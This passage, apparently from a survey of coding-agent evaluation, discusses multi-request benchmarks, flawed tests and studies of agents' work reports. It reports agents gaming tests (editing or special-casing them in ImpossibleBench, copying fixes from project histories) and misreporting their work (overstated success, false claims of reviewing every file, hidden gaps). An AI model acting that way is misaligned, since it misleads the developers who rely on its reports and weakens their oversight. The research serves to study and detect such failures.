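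Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when agents work through many requests this way. Most of the requests ask for new or changed features rather than bug fixes, but the agents use the same loop and tools.

### Twenty requests in a row

The BOBA-Bench benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is based on a real change that the project's developers made, together with its tests. A language model wrote the specification from those tests without seeing the developers' code. The median change is 73 lines long, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified. The projects are small, though, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

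Each request starts a new conversation, with the code as the previous one left it. When the agent submits its work, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result, or that more requests will follow. Work that fails its own hidden tests is a *silent miss*, and work that breaks a previously passing test is a *regression*. In either case, the next request arrives with no mention of the failure.

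A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test. A stricter measure also requires every request to succeed the first time, without ever breaking a passing test. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models with mini-swe-agent, with eight attempts per chain:

| Model | Chains completed (pass@1) | Completed without any failure (strict) | Completed in at least one of eight attempts | Requests completed within chains |
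|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 60.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 71.8% |
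| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains, and about 40% without any failure along the way. The harness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because on a subset of 58 chains, four of the models completed no more chains with any of three other harnesses, including Codex CLI and OpenHands, than with the original one.

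### Why the same agents complete 95% of requests, or 66–84%

Cuadron and Gupta also report that agents complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time. This figure differs from those in the last column of the table because the agent started from code in which every earlier request had passed its tests, rather than from the code left by its own earlier work.

The figures in the table also count the same failure more than once. A request counts as completed only if the agent also fixes any tests still failing from earlier requests. If an agent fails request 5 and never repairs the failure, requests 6 to 20 all count as incomplete, even if the agent did all the new work correctly. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests.

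The 95% figure makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only points the agent could reach with all its earlier work correct, after retries if necessary. This leaves out some of the hardest parts of the chains.

### How small failure rates add up

Small failure rates compound over the requests in a chain, as they do over the steps of a single run. If each request fails independently with probability q, the chance of completing all 20 requests without a failure is (1 − q)²⁰. That chance is 54% for a failure rate of 3%, 36% for 5% and 29% for 6%.

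The strict results fit this formula closely. In chains with no failure so far, the next request had about a 3% to 6% chance of producing one, depending on the model. The formula predicts that 56.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts will be free of failures, and the measured share was 55.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it predicts 28.7%, and the measured share was 27.5%. The predictions were too high for all ten models, by at most 2.9 percentage points.

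This agreement doesn't cover what happens after a mistake, because the strict measure stops at the first one. After that, failures are no longer independent. Agents introduced a new failure in 6.6% of requests that started from code with no failing tests, but in 15.8% of requests that started from code with an earlier failure.

Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain later passed again, usually within one or two requests. Because of these repairs, 10 to 15 percentage points more chains pass the final check than the strict check.

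### Who wrote the code, and whether it was correct

The higher failure rate on broken code doesn't prove that the broken code causes the failures. Agents might write code that is hard to build on, or difficult chains might contain both more mistakes and harder requests. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

In one experiment, each agent received the same request on two versions of a project, one built by the developers and one by the agent itself. Both versions had passed all the tests so far. Across eleven models, success on the agent's own code was on average one point lower than on the developers' code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points. Agents' code is therefore almost as good a base as human code, provided it is correct.

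For the second explanation, they let five models continue after a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The failure rate averaged 27%, compared with 9% after a request that had passed. But requests that follow a miss may be harder, so three of the models also attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failure rate after a request that passed | Failure rate after a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, but on the developers' code |
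|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The requests after a miss were harder for Fable 5 and Astra, which accounts for about 9 points of the increase for each. The broken code accounts for the rest, and for all of Kimi K3's increase. The part attributed to broken code is small enough to be chance for Fable 5, but not for Astra or Kimi K3.

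Failures became more common as unrepaired mistakes accumulated. Fable 5 failed 12.7% of requests when the code contained one such mistake, 36.1% with two and 66.1% with four. This comparison is less reliable because difficult chains collect more mistakes.

### How mistakes get past the agent

One of the failed chains comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, markers a programmer writes above a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. Request 9 then asked for all three to work together on one function.

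GPT-5.6 had added the two decorators while working on request 8. In the new conversation, it saw from the project's history that they were recent and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It then changed them so that they no longer registered anything when used alone. The visible tests for that part of the library and the hidden test for request 9 passed, but two hidden tests for request 8 began to fail and kept failing until the end of the chain.

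The first failure in a chain of requests included a regression in 44% of cases, and 85% of these regressions broke something that an earlier request in the chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, the code for the new request passed all of that request's tests and only older behaviour broke, so testing only the new feature would have missed the failure.

The agents' own tests did little to prevent this. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests. The failure rate for all submissions was 8.6%, which implies roughly 9% for those without a passing run.

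Asking a model to review the finished code didn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta paired wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request, and had all ten models judge each implementation separately. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The sample was hard, since an agent had already submitted every wrong version as finished.

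BOBA-Bench probably makes the agents look worse than they would in a well-run project, partly because it hides its tests from them. Developers usually add new tests to the repository along with a change, so a later agent can run them. When the researchers left the tests for earlier requests in the repository, two models' success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points, even though the models started from correct code.

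Some of the hidden tests may also be unfair. A language model that re-examined disputed failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. However, another model or attempt had passed nearly all of the disputed requests.

### What one message can repair

In another version of the experiment, the agent received the old specification again after a failed request, in a new conversation, with a message that verification had failed but no explanation of what was wrong. It had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

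Having agents make repairs in a new conversation raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points, while GPT-5.6 gained only one. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test at some point, from 35% to 41%. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this increase to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out how the code works before it can fix it.

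Once a mistake is successfully repaired, it seems to stop affecting later work. In a related test where the agent kept its conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repair, depending on the model, and 23% to 31% of the time without one. Part of this gap may exist because the repaired mistakes were the easier ones.

Naming the failing tests helped much more than the bare message. With new conversations, it raised the share of misses repaired in one round from 16.8% to 44.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 12.6% to 37.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised the share to only 28.8% and 14.4%, respectively. But the agents also changed more code when they knew which tests had failed, and they broke a passing test in about 12% of these repair rounds, compared with 7% and 5% after the bare message.

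The message was always true in these experiments, but Cuadron and Gupta also tested false alarms with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up where the agent kept its conversation. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit. The person or program supplying the message can therefore be wrong occasionally, but not often.

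### The same agent, the same task, a different result

Each agent attempted every chain eight times, which shows how consistent it is. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash have similar pass@1 scores, 53.2% and 51.1%, but Astra completed only 63.9% of chains at least once, while GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5%. Dividing pass@1 by the share of chains completed at least once gives an agent's average success rate on those chains, which is 83% for Astra and 66% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Astra is more predictable, but GLM-5.3-Flash gains more from repeated attempts if somebody can tell which one worked.

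All ten models failed all eight attempts on 19 chains, which would almost never happen if every attempt at every chain had an independent 51% chance of success. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions were unrelated. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in particular requests.

In bug fixing, too, success depends on both luck and the difficulty of the task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models with two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Devstral-2, the strongest model, solved 63.5% of tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so in a typical set of five, about a quarter of the tasks were solved only sometimes.

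Repeated runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences led to different approaches to the bug. Turning off random sampling did not prevent this, because the software that runs a model can still produce slightly different results each time.

A stable overall score can hide this variation. If an agent had a 50% chance of fixing each of 100 bugs in a 500-bug benchmark, and got the same result every time on the rest, its overall score would typically vary by only one percentage point. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports even steadier scores, between 79.6% and 80.6% in five full runs of SWE-bench Verified. But a user with one bug depends on the agent's chance of fixing that bug, which may differ from its overall score.

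Variation between runs can make differences between agents harder to establish. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated one machine-learning task 52 times for each of six combinations of agent and model. Results typically varied more between identical runs than the averages varied between combinations. When combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

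Models with fairly similar average scores can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed when a task is repeated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested agents on business tasks such as customer service and IT support. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4%. Opus 5 would succeed 20 times in a row on an estimated 47.5% of tasks, and Kimi K3 on an estimated 17.6%.

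Consistent results can still be wrong, however. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that fail in the same way on repeated runs, confidently and without any visible sign. BOBA-Bench has an example in the cleo project, where Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests as GPT-5.6 in all eight of its attempts. Someone comparing those attempts would have found that they agreed on the wrong behaviour.

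## Why passing tests do not prove that a bug is fixed

A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result for one input, and the expected result may itself be wrong. In the `date_range` example, an agent could see its tests pass and still leave a bug behind in several ways:

- The agent runs the wrong tests. After the fix, `tests/test_dates.py` passes, but the hotel bills are now wrong, and any tests for `billing.py` are in another file.
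- The agent's own test never reproduces the bug. A test that checks only the first date in the list passes with or without the fix.
- The test repeats the patch's mistake. If the agent changes the report because it believes that `date_range` should leave out the end date, it may also write a test that the dates from 1 to 8 March end on 7 March. This test passes, and it will fail as soon as somebody repairs the function.
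- No available test covers the case that is still broken.

### A wrong patch that passes

The last of these happened with a bug in SymPy, the Python mathematics library. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, use it as their opening example. SymPy refuses to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, however, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2). In slightly simplified form, the code and two patches look like this:

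```python
# Original check
if any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# Patch from CodeStory, a repair tool
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# The developers' fix
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates uses the function `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, SymPy does not simplify the imaginary part of 1 to zero, and Python treats the unevaluated expression as true. The check therefore rejects every point. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The point (1, 2) now works, which fixes the reported failure, and the benchmark's tests pass. But with evaluation off, SymPy now accepts a point with the coordinate *i*, which the original code correctly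 rejected. One more test, with an imaginary coordinate, would have exposed the mistake.

### Tests that agents write

If a bug report comes without a failing test, the agent can write one. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts such a test as reproducing the bug if it fails on the original code and passes with a correct fix, as the tests on SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS list do. The agent doesn't have the correct fix, so it can check only the first condition. A test can fail on the original code for reasons unrelated to the bug, such as a misspelt function name.

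SWE-agent with GPT-4 often wrote tests that failed without reproducing the bug. For 48.2% of 276 issues, the agent wrote at least one test that failed on the original code, but only 16.7% of the issues had such a test that passed once the researchers applied the developers' fix. So in about two-thirds of the issues with a failing test, no test reproduced the bug. A stricter success rate, which also requires that none of the agent's tests fail after the fix, was 15.9%. It rose to 18.5% when the researchers instructed the agent to run its tests before submitting.

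Even these tests helped in choosing patches. When Mündler and colleagues kept only the patches that passed the agent's own tests, the share of correct ones more than doubled, to 47.8%. However, this filter also discarded four out of five correct patches. Agents that could fix an issue couldn't necessarily test it. SWE-agent fixed 50 issues and reproduced 44, but only seven were in both groups, about as many as expected by chance.

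Models newer than GPT-4 write much better tests, though with large gaps. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed descriptions of 165 command-line programs, without the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each, which is a broader task than testing one bug fix. It then ran each suite on the real program and on an average of 74 altered copies, each with one planted fault. A test is valid if it passes on the real program, and a suite catches a fault if at least one valid test fails on the altered copy. In a separate task, the same models wrote the programs from the descriptions.

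| Model | Valid tests | Planted faults caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The better models evidently understood the descriptions, since their own programs passed most of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working program as well raised its share of valid tests to 98.4%, but the model still caught only 38.1% of the faults. The main difficulty is therefore deciding what to test. In one altered copy of a code-search program, the search ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the search with a single file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two files and caught it. Opus 5 missed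 another fault because its test requested a script for one command shell but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for a different shell passed.

These percentages don't show how many ordinary bugs an agent's tests would catch. Egashira and colleagues chose faults that very few reference tests detect, but their descriptions were far more detailed than most documentation. On 30 of the programs, Sol caught 25.5% of the faults with the researchers' descriptions and 4.0% with the projects' own documentation.

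### Wrong patches that benchmarks accept

Developers' tests have gaps too, and a benchmark may not run all the tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three repair tools, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed.

To find mistakes that the full suite also missed, they had a language model compare each patch with the developers' fix and write tests that passed with one and failed with the other. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a bug report may allow several behaviours, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of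 the wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that this inflated the tools' scores by just over six percentage points. The true figure is uncertain because the undecided group is large, and it could be considerably higher.

Project maintainers require more of a patch than correctness. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for this,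 METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Many of those patches may still have fixed the bug. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the reported problem. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, which a human contributor would usually get. METR's result is therefore a better guide to how much work remains after a patch passes the tests than to how many passing patches are wrong.

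### Correct patches that benchmarks reject

Benchmark tests can also reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore flawed.

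In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three issues in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the description of only one.

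METR found far fewer such errors. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This sample was small and came from three projects. OpenAI, by contrast, selected tasks that a model had trouble solving, and flawed tests are more likely in such tasks. Even when a test is unfair, the patch it rejects can still be wrong.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a developer's fix or details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Such memorization helps models pass overly strict tests, because an independent solution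 may fail if it doesn't use the name the developers chose. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. As before, some tests were too strict and some descriptions omitted requirements, but other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers identified this poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

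Both reviews covered only tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they may have missed some lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task required that users with an invitation be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

A patch can also pass because the agent looked up an existing fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

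### Patches aimed at the test

An agent that can see a test may write code to satisfy the test instead of fixing the bug. The two are normally hard to tell apart because a real fix also passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated them by changing tests to contradict the task description, so any patch that passed must have violated the description. The instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong.

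GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote special code for the tested cases.

Agents' pass rates on contradictory tests depended heavily on their instructions and their access to the tests. On short problems, GPT-5's pass rate was above 85% when the prompt asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, and 1% with the strictest wording. Stricter wording helped less on SWE-bench. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered the score on solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only kept that score up but stopped only the agents that relied on editing them. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to flag a faulty task and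 stop, GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, but the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

These rates apply to models from 2025 and to deliberately wrong tests, so they don't measure how often current agents game ordinary tests. But the OpenAI audits found that real tests sometimes conflict with the task description too. When they do, an agent that mainly aims to pass the tests may give up the behaviour the user requested.

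### Should a weak process count against a correct patch?

Some patches pass the tests after a run that gives little reason to trust them. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 47 of the tasks, at least five runs passed, enough to estimate how agents usually solve the task. These tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The researchers classified 10.7% of the passing runs as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached the right outcome by a weak process.

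To score a run, AgentLens labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It merges other passing runs on the same task into a branching map of known solutions, and compares the run with that map. The score is

q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O

where each part ranges from 0 to 100:

- C is the share of steps on the best-matching known path that the run also contains.
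- H measures coherence, or how steadily the run moves from exploration to implementation to verification.
- S is the share of the known solutions' stages that appear in the run.
- W measures how closely the order of stages matches.
- A measures how closely the individual steps and their order match.
- O is 100 if the patch passed and 0 if it failed.

A passing run with a score below 47 is a Lucky Pass. For coherence, let F be the number of forward moves between stages, B the number of backward moves, r the number of blind retries and T the total number of moves. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

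H = 100 × F / (F + B) × (1 − r / T)

Suppose an agent reads some code, edits it and runs a test that fails. It then reads another file, edits again and passes the test. It has made four forward moves and one backward move, so H is 80. If its first edit had passed, H would have been 100. A careful programmer would also go back to read more code after a failed test, so a lower H doesn't always mean worse work.

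The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues sorted all 122 into five groups:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that passed because of gaps in the tests | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

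Passing tests do not establish that a patch is correct, so a weak process can be a useful warning even when the tests pass. If somebody has established that the patch is correct, the process is no reason to reject it, because the code behaves the same however it was produced. A third of the Lucky Passes were partial fixes, so those patches were themselves flawed. In the runs without verification, the patch may well have been correct, but the agent had no evidence for reporting that it was. Repeated guessing is less useful for judging the finished patch than for predicting how the agent will do on the next bug, where guessing may not work or each test may take a lot of time or compute.

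The unusual but valid approaches should not count against an agent. Excluding them lowers the share of Lucky Passes from 10.7% to 9.4%. The score is also imprecise. A related score from the same system ranked a random passing run above a random failing one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score can help reviewers decide which patches to read first, but they still need to read the patches.

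### Patches for security flaws

Incomplete fixes are especially risky in security, because an attacker can look for the inputs that a patch missed. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-management company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, recently disclosed flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. The report covers 6,080 patches, excluding 400 attempts that the company's check flagged for looking up the official fix.

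| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. One flaw, in the Spring AI library, allowed user input to reach a component that could execute it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which may block the demonstrated attack but leaves the dangerous component in place, where a different input might reach it. A safer fix replaces the component with a restricted version.

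1Password chose difficult flaws and deliberately gave the models wrong information in some prompts, so the 26.0% is not a general success rate for security patches. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and 15% when it gave a wrong cause or wrong advice about the fix.

The grading is also weak. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) explains that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, using the official fixes as a reference. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), highlights figures from later in the paper. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced a known bug, and the graders detected it in 24 of them. The official fix used as a reference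 contained the same bug, which the kernel's maintainers corrected one change later.

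## False and unsupported reports of success

A developer who hands a bug to an agent may read only the agent's report of its work, and nothing in the basic ReAct loop ensures that the report is accurate. The model writes it like any other text, by continuing the context with likely words. Tool results in the context make accurate statements more likely, but the model can still write false ones.

The harness returns an error message when a tool call is malformed, but it doesn't compare the model's final report with the trajectory. If the model writes that all tests passed when two failed, the harness sends the report to the user anyway. The report also comes at the end of the run, so no later observation can correct it.

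### Mistakes, unsupported claims, omissions and overclaims

A work report can mislead its reader in four ways, which the `date_range` run can illustrate:

| Problem | Example | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | "The tests in `tests/test_dates.py` pass", when a faulty harness reported a pass for tests that failed | A pass, so the record supports the sentence |
| Claim beyond the evidence | "Other code that uses the function is unaffected" | No check of any other code |
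| Omission | The report leaves out that `billing.py` also uses the function and that the agent never opened it | A search result that lists the file, and no command that opens it |
| Overclaim | "I ran the full test suite" | A command that ran one test file |

None of these labels requires an intent to deceive. A reviewer applies them by comparing the report with the record, so an agent can overclaim by misreading a test log as well as by inventing a result. A claim that goes beyond the evidence may still be true. If `billing.py` had used the function in some harmless way, the sentence about other code would have been correct by luck.

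### Reports in real developer sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports, one per session, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The sessions cover new features and deployment as well as bug fixing. The researchers compared each report with the record of the work before it, and called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those.

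The study examined a separate set of 339 claims to see what agents get wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
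| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although no test had isolated that component |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They depend on what users notice, because a user soon discovers that a feature reported as finished doesn't work, but may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed.

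In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables. Without checking the effect, it reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged. The routine turned out to discard every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

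Such reports take up users' time. After a user challenged a report, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, and the times exclude the user's own reading and testing. Some of this effort went into finishing work that would still have been undone if the report had been accurate. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of them were probably unhappy about the broken software as well as the report.

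### Detecting unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a finished report and the record of the work behind it. The model identifies the claims it can check, compares each with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and a reason. The types of claim in the table above guide these checks. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

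| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Judging from the results, only about a fifth of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful, so a detector can do well on faithful claims fairly easily. FaithDetector's F1 score on unfaithful claims alone was 88.91%, compared with 67.92% for the plain prompt.

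FaithDetector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also raises false alarms when a claim rests on a reasonable inference. In one session, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag an honest mistake, because the record supports it. The scores also depend on human labels, which Yang and colleagues warn may share some of the detector's errors. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the detector may do worse in a company with different tools. The researchers did not test whether its warnings lead developers to make better decisions. They suggest using its output as feedback in training, but warn that models might then learn to evade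 it.

### Claiming to have reviewed every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on file review, not repair. Three of the five tasks in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, involve code: a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two are checking mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work. Each task covers 100 to about 500 files, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

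When an agent reports that it reviewed files, that part of its report is easy to verify. The researchers identified the lines that appear in only one file. They counted a file as opened if a tool result showed the agent at least one of that file's unique lines. This standard is lenient, since an agent gets credit for a long file after seeing one line of it.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs by twelve models, the agent left at least one file unopened. It misled the user in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, either by explicitly claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%).

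| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete reviews: claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned | Incomplete reviews: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
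| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40 because it refused the three code tasks. The ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but it did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 admitted gaps most often but still falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of the cases where it had left files unopened.

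The false claims often hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. The higher rate was partly because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

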